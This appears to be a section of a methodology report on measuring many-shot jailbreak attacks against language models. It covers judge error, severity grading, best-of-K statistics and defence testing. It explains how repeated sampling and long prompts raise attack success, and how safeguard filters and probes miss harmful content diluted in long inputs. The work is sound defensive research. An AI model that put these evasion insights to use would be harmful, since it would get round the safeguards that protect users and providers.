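The choice of judge hardly affects the measured rate of harmful answers when the true rate is 60%, but at 1% it matters more than the choice of model. If the judge has a false positive rate of 5%, an increase in the true rate from 1% to 2% would raise the measured rate only from 5.9% to 6.7%, and most evaluations are too small to detect that change. The same judge may therefore be adequate for 512-shot prompts but useless for zero-shot prompts.

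Correcting the result with the formula is risky at such low rates. The exact measured rate in the example is 5.85%. If the evaluator underestimates the FPR as 4%, the corrected rate is about 2.2%, more than double the true rate. An estimate of 6% makes the corrected rate negative. Estimating the FPR precisely takes many human labels, since even a judge that wrongly flags none of 300 harmless answers could have an FPR as high as 1%.

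Having people read every flagged answer is usually better. In the example, they would read 585 answers and confirm 90. If the judge's TPR is known to be about 90%, dividing 90 by that rate corrects the estimate to 100. Finding the missed answers directly is much harder, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged answers are harmful. A random sample of 200 would probably contain none of them.

A measured rate near zero limits how many false positives there can be. Kim and colleagues' judge flagged no answers from Llama-3.1-70B at 16 medium-length demonstrations, so it can't have been flagging many harmless answers there. It could still have missed harmful ones.

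### Judge errors may change along the curve

The correction assumes that one pair of error rates applies at every shot count. There are good reasons to doubt this for many-shot tests, although they are inferred from how judges and demonstrations work and have not been measured.

Harmless answers change as the prompt grows. With no demonstrations, nearly all of them are plain refusals, which most judges recognise easily. After hundreds of demonstrations, a model may still avoid giving harmful content but produce vague, broken or irrelevant text in the demonstrations' format. A judge might wrongly flag 1% of plain refusals and 30% of these poor answers. If all the answers at zero shots are refusals, and those at 256 shots are half refusals and half poor answers, the measured rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 15.5%, although the model hasn't given any.

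Judging errors can also hide a rise in harmful answers. Demonstrations with short answers lead the model to answer briefly, and a judge that expects detailed steps may miss harm in a few lines. If the true rate of harmful answers climbs from 40% to 60% while the judge's true positive rate drops from 90% to 60%, the share of all answers that are correctly flagged as harmful stays at 36%. The evaluator would see a plateau and might conclude that further demonstrations had no effect.

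People therefore need to check the judge at several shot counts, including zero, the highest count and at least one point where the curve is rising. At each of these, an evaluator could take 50 answers that the judge flagged and 50 that it didn't, and mix them so that readers can't tell which is which. Suppose the judge flagged 40% of all answers at 128 shots, and the readers find that 45 of the 50 flagged answers are harmful, along with 5 of the 50 unflagged ones. The estimated true rate at 128 shots is:

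0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.42

This estimate doesn't require the TPR or FPR, and it uses only answers from the shot count in question. The 90% confirmation rate shouldn't be used at other shot counts, because it depends on how common harmful answers are at each one. If the judge flags very few answers at zero shots, readers should check all of them.

With 100 answers at each of four shot counts, two readers would make 800 judgments per model. Samples this small will reveal a judge that fails badly at high shot counts, but not a shift of a few percentage points. When time is limited, it makes sense to check more answers where the main comparison between models depends on the judge. Evaluators should keep every answer and label, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without detailed records.

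### What one percentage hides about severity

An attack success rate gives every harmful answer the same weight. A model that writes ten abusive messages in 100 attempts has the same rate as one that writes ten working exploits for unpatched software. The rate also depends on whether the evaluator scores single attempts or the best of several, but neither method measures how serious the answers are.

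Researchers and companies often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but "contest severity" and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. A shared severity scale would show which part of the assessment they disagree about, though it would not end the disputes.

Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks when it re-released Claude Fable 5, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, dates to July 2026. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for a finding of no real consequence to CJS-4 for a critical one, and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a technique on four points and add the scores:

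- Capability gain is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the final level when they think the total understates the risk, but they can't lower it.

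Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, under the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same output would be CJS-0. A severity grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

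By this reasoning, a many-shot attack's success rate does not determine how dangerous it is. The basic technique has been public since 2024, so it would presumably get the highest score for discoverability. It would still be rated CJS-0 against an old model whose answers add nothing to freely available tools, even if it succeeded 73% of the time. A 2% success rate against a far more capable model could be much more serious. A success rate across varied cyber tasks comes closest to measuring breadth and provides little information about capability gain.

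Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk cyber requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. An evaluator who treated every answer that got past its filter as proof of serious harm would therefore count some that Anthropic regards as minor.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for grading software vulnerabilities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. Agreeing on what to grade would help, although two assessors can still score the same jailbreak differently.

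Adding scores together can give a broad, easy technique with modest effects the same total as a narrow one that produces something extremely dangerous. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting assessors raise a level, but that depends on their judgment. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total, and an evaluator should publish both.

Both scales grade a technique, whereas a many-shot evaluation produces hundreds of answers. An evaluator can still assess each answer for capability gain by having experts sort the harmful ones into those that add nothing to public sources, those that would help a novice, and those that would help a specialist. Plotting each group against shot count would show whether longer prompts produce answers that are more dangerous or only a larger number of trivial ones. Capability gain changes as public tools improve, so anyone repeating the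 test a year later should regrade the old answers along with the new ones.

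## Repeated attempts, sample size and uncertainty

Because a language model normally samples its answers at random, an evaluator must decide how many answers to collect for each target request and how to count them. These choices can change one model's attack success rate from 0% to 50%. They also affect how precise the result is, because ten answers to one request usually provide less information than one answer to each of ten requests.

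### One attempt and the best of K

The one-attempt rate is the chance that a single sampled answer to a target request is harmful. The best-of-K rate is the share of requests for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. If a request has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

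1 − (1 − p)^K

For a whole test, the evaluator applies this formula to each request separately and then averages the results. Averaging the chances first gives a different answer. In every row of this table, the mean one-attempt rate is 1%:

| Chance of success per attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
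| 10% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A one-attempt rate of 1% can therefore mean a best-of-100 rate anywhere from 1% to 63%. The best-of-100 rate is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable, so putting the average one-attempt rate into the formula tends to overstate the risk from repeated attempts.

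Using each request's own measured rate causes the opposite error. Suppose a request succeeds 0.5% of the time. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful ones and recording a rate of zero, even though 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error on 159 HarmBench requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. When they used 100 answers per request to predict the best-of-1,000 rate, the simple formula was off by an average of 12 percentage points.

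The average error fell to 1.7 points when the requests' success chances were assumed to follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests that still resist shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If 60% resist after 100 attempts and the fitted exponent is 0.3, about 30% will resist after 1,000. The forecast depends on how many requests have tiny but non-zero chances, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. The tests used attacks other than many-shot prompting, so a many-shot evaluator should check the method on some requests with the full number of attempts.

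An evaluator who has collected at least K answers per request does not need this assumption. If *c* of *n* answers are harmful, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of K answers that contain at least one harmful answer. With 2 harmful answers out of 20, the best-of-5 estimate is 45%, compared with 41% from the simple formula.

More attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the request was less effective than using a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more effective by the fifteenth.

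### A score from 392 attempts against a score from one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two rates. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported 89% success on Llama 2 13B Chat for their attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for a rival attack, GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. It used 49 settings with eight answers each, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 answers for the judge. GCG took 500 steps to optimise a string of characters to add to the request, but then got only one answer. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt would give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two scores don't show which attack is more effective.

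Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers per request at each setting to find out how much the settings themselves contributed. The one-attempt success rate stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others. These changes largely cancelled out in the average one-attempt rate, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

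Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether repeating an unmodified request could match more elaborate jailbreaks. They used 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreaks using about 50 attempts each but had tried each unmodified request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unmodified request from Llama 2 7B Chat, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The strongest jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88%, with a different judge.

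The 83% figure is a poor estimate of how often that model can be made to cause harm. Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and the model had answered 31% of them on the first attempt in the original study. The test also used a temperature of 2.0, far above ordinary settings. The result does show that an attack measured over 50 attempts needs to be compared with a baseline that uses the same number.

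*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated the exercise at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software it used. With one answer per request on 50 unmodified AdvBench requests, Llama 2 7B scored 0% on all three of the study's judges. With 100 answers per request, it scored 50% on the judge that graded content and 100% on the judge that only checked for refusal phrases. An informal manual review found about 42%. Repeated sampling magnifies judge error, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers.

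### Which rate fits which attacker

The best-of-K rate is realistic for an attacker who can retry cheaply, avoid being blocked and recognise a successful answer. Cost does little to deter retries, even with very long prompts. At $3 per million input tokens, 100 attempts with a 512-shot prompt of 102,400 tokens would cost about $31. Account suspensions may limit attackers more. If a provider closes an account after three flagged requests, the best-of-3 rate is more realistic than the best-of-100, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

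If only one of the 100 sets of laboratory instructions a novice collects works, the novice may have no way to tell which. The one-attempt rate is then closer to the real risk. It also fits an attack that gets only one chance, such as malicious text in a document that a model reads once.

A provider can use the one-attempt rate to estimate the total number of harmful answers if the test requests resemble those that users send. If 0.1% of attack attempts succeed and users make a million of them, the expected number is 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give dangerous answers over billions of requests. They forecast such failures from the highest success chances in a small set of queries, and their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries.

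Some attackers need an attack that works every time, for example to run an automated service. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as a success only if all K attempts succeed. An attack with a 90% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to work at least once in ten attempts but has only a 35% chance of working in all ten. A paper could report either figure as "attack success rate over ten attempts", so evaluators have to state how they count successes.

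### Intervals for small samples

Evaluators usually express the uncertainty in a measured rate as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that should include the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook method, the normal or Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate *p*. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of requests. If none of the requests succeed, this formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty.

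The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *p* as the measured rate and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The table compares the two methods for 50 requests with one answer each.

| Successes out of 50 | Measured rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | 2% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
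| 10 | 20% | 8.9% to 31.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% |
| 25 | 50% | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% |

Zero successes in 50 requests are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, using a two-sided 95% interval. A one-sided 95% bound, which limits the rate only from above, gives about 6%. For zero successes in n requests, the upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), where z is about 1.96, so the limit falls to 3.7% with 100 requests and 0.4% with 1,000.

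In simulated tests of 100 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals instead. The choice matters less in larger tests. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), with 300 texts and a rate of 88%, it changes the interval's limits by only half a percentage point.

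### Five orderings of 50 requests are not 250 trials

Kim and colleagues ran each of their 50 requests with five orderings of the demonstrations, giving 250 answers at each prompt length. Using *n* = 250 in the Wilson formula would make the interval too narrow, because the five answers to one request tend to have the same outcome. If five of the 50 requests succeeded in every ordering and the other 45 never did, the measured rate would be 10%. Treating the answers as 250 independent trials would give an interval of 6.9% to 14.3%, but the test would contain only 50 independent results, for which the interval is 4.3% to 21.4%.

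Repeated answers to the same request are rarely fully independent or perfectly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between them, five answers to each of 50 requests give about as much information as 250 ÷ (1 + 4ρ) independent answers. That is 250 when ρ is 0, about 83 when it is 0.5, and 50 when it is 1.

Kim and colleagues' published error bars show only how much the results varied between orderings, not how much the rate might change with another 50 requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes these two sources of variation as prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A model that always answers the same ten requests out of 50 would score 20% on every run, so its error bar across runs would be zero, but its Wilson interval would be 11% to 33%.

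Standard errors can be much too small when they treat related questions or repeated trials as independent. In Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, standard errors that accounted for related questions were up to three times as large as those that didn't. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider after grouping repeated trials. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

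A practical remedy is to resample by request, a form of the bootstrap. From a test of 50 requests, a program draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the answers to each drawn request, at every shot count, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated results form the interval. This works for a one-attempt rate, a best-of-K rate or an average over the success curve.

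Resampling a test with no harmful answers can't produce any, so the interval would again have zero width. In that case, the evaluator should use the Wilson limit, with the number of requests as *n*. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals for small sets of grouped questions.

Sharing a few lists of demonstrations across all requests groups the results by list as well as by request, and resampling by request does not capture the variation between lists. Three lists are too few to estimate that variation well, so the evaluator should use more lists or plot a separate curve for each.

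### Comparing models on the same requests

When two models face the same requests, the evaluator should compare them request by request. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests against model A and 12 of 100 against model B. If the models had faced different requests, this gap would be weak evidence of a real difference, because equally resistant models would show a gap at least this large about 12% of the time (a p-value of about 0.12).

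When two models are tested on the same requests, the strength of the evidence for a difference depends on how many requests succeed against both, which the two success rates don't show. If an attack succeeds against both models on 11 of 100 requests, against only A on nine and against only B on one, then B did better on nine of the ten requests where the results differed. An exact sign test, also called McNemar's test, gives a p-value of 0.02. If the attack instead succeeds against both on two requests, against only A on 18 and against only B on ten, the success rates are still 20% and 12%, but the p-value rises to 0.18.

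With one answer per request, the smallest difference between models that can also give a sign-test p-value below 0.05 is six requests, all in the same direction. On a 50-request test, a gap of less than 12 percentage points therefore can't reach that level. When each request has several answers, the evaluator can average them for each request and compare the averages.

Comparing more models creates more chances for a false positive. Six models form 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction to every comparison the evaluator runs, including those left out of the report. Holm's method compares the smallest of 15 p-values with 0.05 ÷ 15, or about 0.003, the next with 0.05 ÷ 14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value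 above its threshold. If the smallest p-value were 0.02, none of the 15 differences would be significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead extends the paired comparison to a single test for any difference among the models.

### Reporting the worst of many shot counts

The highest point on a success curve is biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of shot counts tested. Suppose a model's true success rate is 2% at every shot count. On a test of 50 requests, the chance of three or more successes (a measured rate of at least 6%) at any one shot count is about 8%. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening at least once is 22% with three shot counts and 56% with ten. A model tested at more shot counts would therefore tend to look less safe even if nothing else differed.

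Instead of retesting the worst shot count, the evaluator can identify it on half the requests and report its success rate on the other half. Another option is to widen the intervals so that they hold for all the shot counts together. For ten counts, a simple correction uses 99.5% intervals instead of 95%. If none of 50 requests succeed at any count, this raises the upper limit for each count from 7.1% to 13.6%. Showing that a model stays below a given rate at every shot count therefore takes more data than showing it at one.

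### How many requests it takes to tell 2% from 5%

Miller gives a formula for the number of requests needed to detect a gap of size δ between two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) ÷ δ²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The term ω² is the variance, across requests, of the difference between the two models' chances of a harmful answer. The σ² terms measure the randomness in each model's answers, and K is the number of answers per request.

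If each model answers each request once and the two models' results are unrelated, the bracket equals 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0671. Dividing by 0.03² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 590 requests for each model. If the models face the same requests, and half of those that succeed against the safer model also succeed against the other, the number falls to about 430. If all of them do, it falls to about 250. These figures are approximate because the normal formula is less reliable with so few successes.

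If attacks succeed 2% of the time on one model and 5% on another, a 50-request test would produce only about one success on the first and two or three on the second, far too few to separate the models. Larger gaps need much less data, and separate sets of about 36 requests are enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 50% one. Running only 40 requests on the longest prompts can therefore reveal a severe weakness but can't rank two highly resistant models. At 512 shots and 200 tokens per demonstration, 590 requests use about 60 million tokens, which costs about $180 per model at $3 per million tokens.

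Collecting more answers per request can partly make up for having fewer requests. Ten answers to each of 59 requests would be as informative as one answer to each of 590 if every request had the same chance of success, but the extra answers would add nothing if each request always succeeded or always failed. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Wang found that in paired comparisons on ordinary benchmarks, prediction noise (variation between answers to the same question) is usually larger than data noise (variation between questions), which favours extra answers. Refusals may behave differently, so a pilot with several answers per request is the safest way to decide how many to collect.

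Lowering the temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce the noise, because it might turn a request's 40% chance of success into 0%, or a 60% chance into 100%. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

### What a results table should state

Readers need the raw counts and the counting rule to check an interval or convert one kind of rate into another. The table below uses invented figures to show the minimum they need for one model at one shot count.

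| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Shots and typical prompt length | 256 shots, 51,200 tokens |
| Target requests | 200 |
| Demonstration lists | 5, each used with every request |
| Answers per request | 10, two for each list, at temperature 1.0 |
| One-attempt rate | 120 of 2,000 answers, 6.0% (3.8% to 8.4%, resampled by request) |
| Best-of-10 rate | 40 of 200 requests, 20.0% (15.0% to 26.1%, Wilson) |
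| Unmodified requests, best of 10 | 2 of 200 requests, 1.0% (0.3% to 3.6%, Wilson) |
| Gap from model B on the same requests | 3.0 points in one-attempt rate (0.9 to 5.1, resampled by request) |
| Comparisons run | 10 shot counts, with 256 chosen in advance |

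## Testing defences as prompts grow longer

A defence can flatten a success curve, so that added demonstrations stop raising the attack success rate, or shift it to the right, so that the same rise starts later. A short test can't distinguish the two. Suppose attack success on an undefended model reaches 10% at 128 demonstrations, and a defence forces the attacker to use eight times as many. A test that ends at 512 demonstrations would show few successful attacks, yet the rate would still reach 10% at 1,024. At 200 tokens per demonstration, that prompt takes about 205,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token context window.

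### Safety training in the 2024 study

Anil and colleagues used their power-law fit to distinguish training that only forces an attacker to use more demonstrations (a higher intercept) from training that makes each added demonstration less effective (a slope closer to zero). They measured the intercept and slope at several points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely after few or no demonstrations, but the slope did not move closer to zero.

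The team then trained models directly on many-shot prompts. The supervised version used prompts with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, but the team always trained the model to give a harmless final answer. On test prompts with up to 30 examples, the intercept rose again and the slope barely changed.

After enough of this training, adding more harmless examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely, apparently because the model already gave such answers by default. Harmful examples kept their effect, so the model could still pick up a harmful pattern from the prompt.

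For the reinforcement learning version, the team trained a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. A preference model, which scores answers during training, penalised harmful ones. The result was the same, and varying the share of many-shot prompts up to half of the training mix made no qualitative difference.

These tests measured log-likelihood, so some of the remaining slope could come from the model learning a writing style from the demonstrations. The results are good evidence that the model still learned from harmful examples, but they don't show how often it would have written a harmful answer at 30 shots.

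A long enough delay might still protect a model with a limited context window, but Anil and colleagues point out that combined attacks shorten the delay. Longer windows also make room for longer attacks, and the longest windows in April 2024 were about 250 times the usual size in early 2023. With an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of zero, training would have had to raise the intercept parameter C about sixteenfold just to keep the attack out of reach.

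### Training that did flatten the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that fine-tuning can flatten the slope after all. Its training set for Llama-3.1-8B had about 4,000 examples, with prompts limited to 8,192 tokens. Some examples were many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. The others were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

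The study combined this training with input sanitisation, in which the provider removes the special markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker then has to invent substitutes, so half of the attacks in the training data used invented labels. The table shows the percentage of answers judged inappropriate by Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the longest attacks, with 100 requests per set.

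| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults, same source as training | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Fine-tuning worked on questions from sources outside the training data, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of topics. Sanitisation alone worked on harmful questions but not on insults. According to the paper, it may have worked partly because the small model struggled to make sense of unfamiliar labels, in which case sanitisation would protect a more capable model less.

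The paper attributes its disagreement with the 2024 result to the substitute labels in its training data, but test length may also be a reason. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on 30, whereas the later study trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48 shots. The later study therefore shows that fine-tuning can work at the lengths it covers, but not that the protection extends to longer prompts.

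On one of the four sets, harmful questions from the training source, negative log-likelihood still fell slowly as shots increased. The study estimates that harmful answers would begin at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the limit it used but a small part of a current context window. On the other three sets, the fitted slope was flat or slightly favoured the defence.

The usefulness tests were unusually broad. Fine-tuning reduced over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It did not change accuracy on a task the model could learn only from the examples in its prompt (up to 64). Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, did not differ significantly. But when judges compared answers side by side in long harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's answers by more than two to one. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its explanatory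 style, which the MT-Bench scores did not reflect.

Training on longer examples might extend the protection. Huang and colleagues built a set of 17,000 safety examples averaging 40,900 tokens. They found that short safety examples could not replace long ones in training, and reported that the benefits of the long ones carried over to other context lengths.

### Defences that add text to the prompt

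A provider can also add text to each prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0. One put 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack. The other put a written warning before the attack and a second warning after the target request. At 205 shots, the refusal examples lowered attack success from 61% to 54%, and the warnings lowered it to 2%.

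The test used 256 questions, so 2% is about five harmful answers, with a Wilson interval of roughly 0.8% to 4.5%. The seven-point drop from the refusal examples could be due to chance, although the team saw a similarly small effect at other lengths. These were deception questions according to the paper's main text, but covered every harm category according to the appendix. The appendix's description fits the numbers better, because Claude 2.0's undefended rate at 205 shots was 73% for deception and averaged 59% across the four categories.

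The warnings look like an easy and effective defence, but Anil and colleagues did not test whether they make the model less useful. A model that has just read two warnings about trickery might refuse harmless requests or ignore legitimate examples. Until someone measures this, the 2% result shows only that added text can block the attack.

The position of the added text probably explains part of the difference between the two defences. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, from May 2026, introduced SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success at 32 shots was 63.5% without the defence, 58.0% with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the target request. The refusal examples in the 2024 test all came at the start.

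SafeEnd also lowered attack success on HarmBench requests from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from about 10% to between 4% and 5% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was still 55.0% with ten refusal examples, the study's version of the 2024 defence, and 25.0% and 28.0% with two methods that retrain the model.

More important for long prompts, attack success with the defence applied stayed at or below 4.2% on all four models in that test from 32 to 256 shots. It showed no sign of the eventual rise that would be expected if the defence only delayed the attack. But the study's prompts averaged only a few thousand tokens, so this result provides little evidence about much longer ones.

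Because SafeEnd's example comes after the user's request, the model might respond to the example instead of the user. The usefulness tests suggest that it doesn't. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and scores on two long-document benchmarks fell by 0.4 points or less. Over-refusal also barely changed:

| Model and test | No defence | SafeEnd | Retraining (MUSE) |
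|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

XSTest and OKTest consist of harmless questions that a cautious model might refuse. They don't test what happens when a user supplies 200 harmless examples and asks the model to continue the pattern, and SafeEnd then adds a refusal at the end. The long-document benchmarks don't either, since they consist of questions about texts.

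Instructions at the top of a prompt may lose their effect as the prompt grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared a written safety instruction with defences that adjust the model's internal activations at every token. The instruction was competitive in short prompts, but enough padding made the model do worse than it did with no instruction. The best internal adjustment remained effective at every length tested. Testing only short prompts would have made the two kinds of defence look about equal.

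### Why safeguard filters miss harmful content in long inputs

Safeguard filters read the same long prompts as the models they protect, but they can fail for a different reason. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 filters, two of them in both strict and loose modes. They placed short harmful or harmless samples inside Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful samples caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points across the 15 settings, while the share of harmless samples correctly passed fell by about one point.

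Some filters failed almost completely on long samples. WildGuard caught 86% of the harmful samples at 256 words and less than 0.1% at 32,768, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's detection rate fell only from 84% to 69%. The rate for Llama Guard 3, which the SafeEnd study used as its judge, fell from 66% to 15%. This drop is another reason to show a judge only the target request and the answer.

Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs to separate the effect of length from that of dilution, repeating each harmful sample until it filled the whole text. Detection fell from 85% to 68% as these inputs grew longer, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when harmless text surrounded the sample. Most of the loss therefore comes from the shrinking share of harmful text, though length also has an effect.

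Measurements inside six of the filters support this account. As harmless text grew, each filter's attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five. When the researchers restricted the filters to the harmful passage, detection rose from 48% to 70%. Restricting them to the same amount of random harmless text lowered it to 24%, so shortening the input did not help by itself.

The six filters caught an average of 93% of many-shot attacks at about 4,000 words but only 39% in the longest group, which reached about 58,000 words. Detection fell even though many-shot prompts are mostly harmful text, which should make dilution matter less. One filter, YuFeng-XGuard, caught just 11% overall because 88% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations taking over the filter's behaviour, so a filter that is itself a language model can be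 vulnerable to the attack it is supposed to detect.

The most effective remedy tested splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece, and flags the whole input if any piece is flagged. With this method, all six filters caught every many-shot attack. But the many-shot set contained no harmless prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored just as well.

False alarms are a serious concern because the chance of at least one grows with the number of pieces. A 32,768-word input splits into 256 pieces of 128 words. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, and the errors are independent, it will flag 23% of harmless inputs of that length. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, it will flag 92% of those inputs.

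On the main set, which did include harmless samples, splitting almost doubled the average score at the greatest length, from 40 to 79 on a measure that also penalises false alarms. However, the team had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several filters flagged as unsafe, which would tend to keep false alarms low. Splitting also helped when the surrounding text was real conversation, computer code or Chinese, though the score for conversation reached only 71.

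Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a detection rate alone can be misleading. They tested activation probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations, on requests for help with cyberattacks. Each long attack hid one request in a large amount of code. Harmless prompts made in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

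| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Sliding-window probe, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum-score probe with 20 heads, trained on short prompts | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The first probe missed only 10.0% of short attacks, so it would have looked adequate in a test that used only short prompts. The last probe caught every long attack but also flagged most harmless long prompts, which would make it unusable. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The sliding-window probe came close to the same result without long training data. It scored ten tokens at a time and took the highest score, so the surrounding code could not dilute the signal from an attack.

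### Requirements for a defence test

A defence test should run well past the longest prompts used to develop the defence, and up to the product's length limit if the budget allows. At 200 tokens each, a million-token window holds 5,000 demonstrations, about 20 times the highest number used in the studies above. If testing the full range costs too much, an evaluator can run a small sample at the limit and state that the main curve stops at a shorter length.

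| Defence | Longest attacks tested | Harmless long inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, Anil and colleagues | 205 shots | None |
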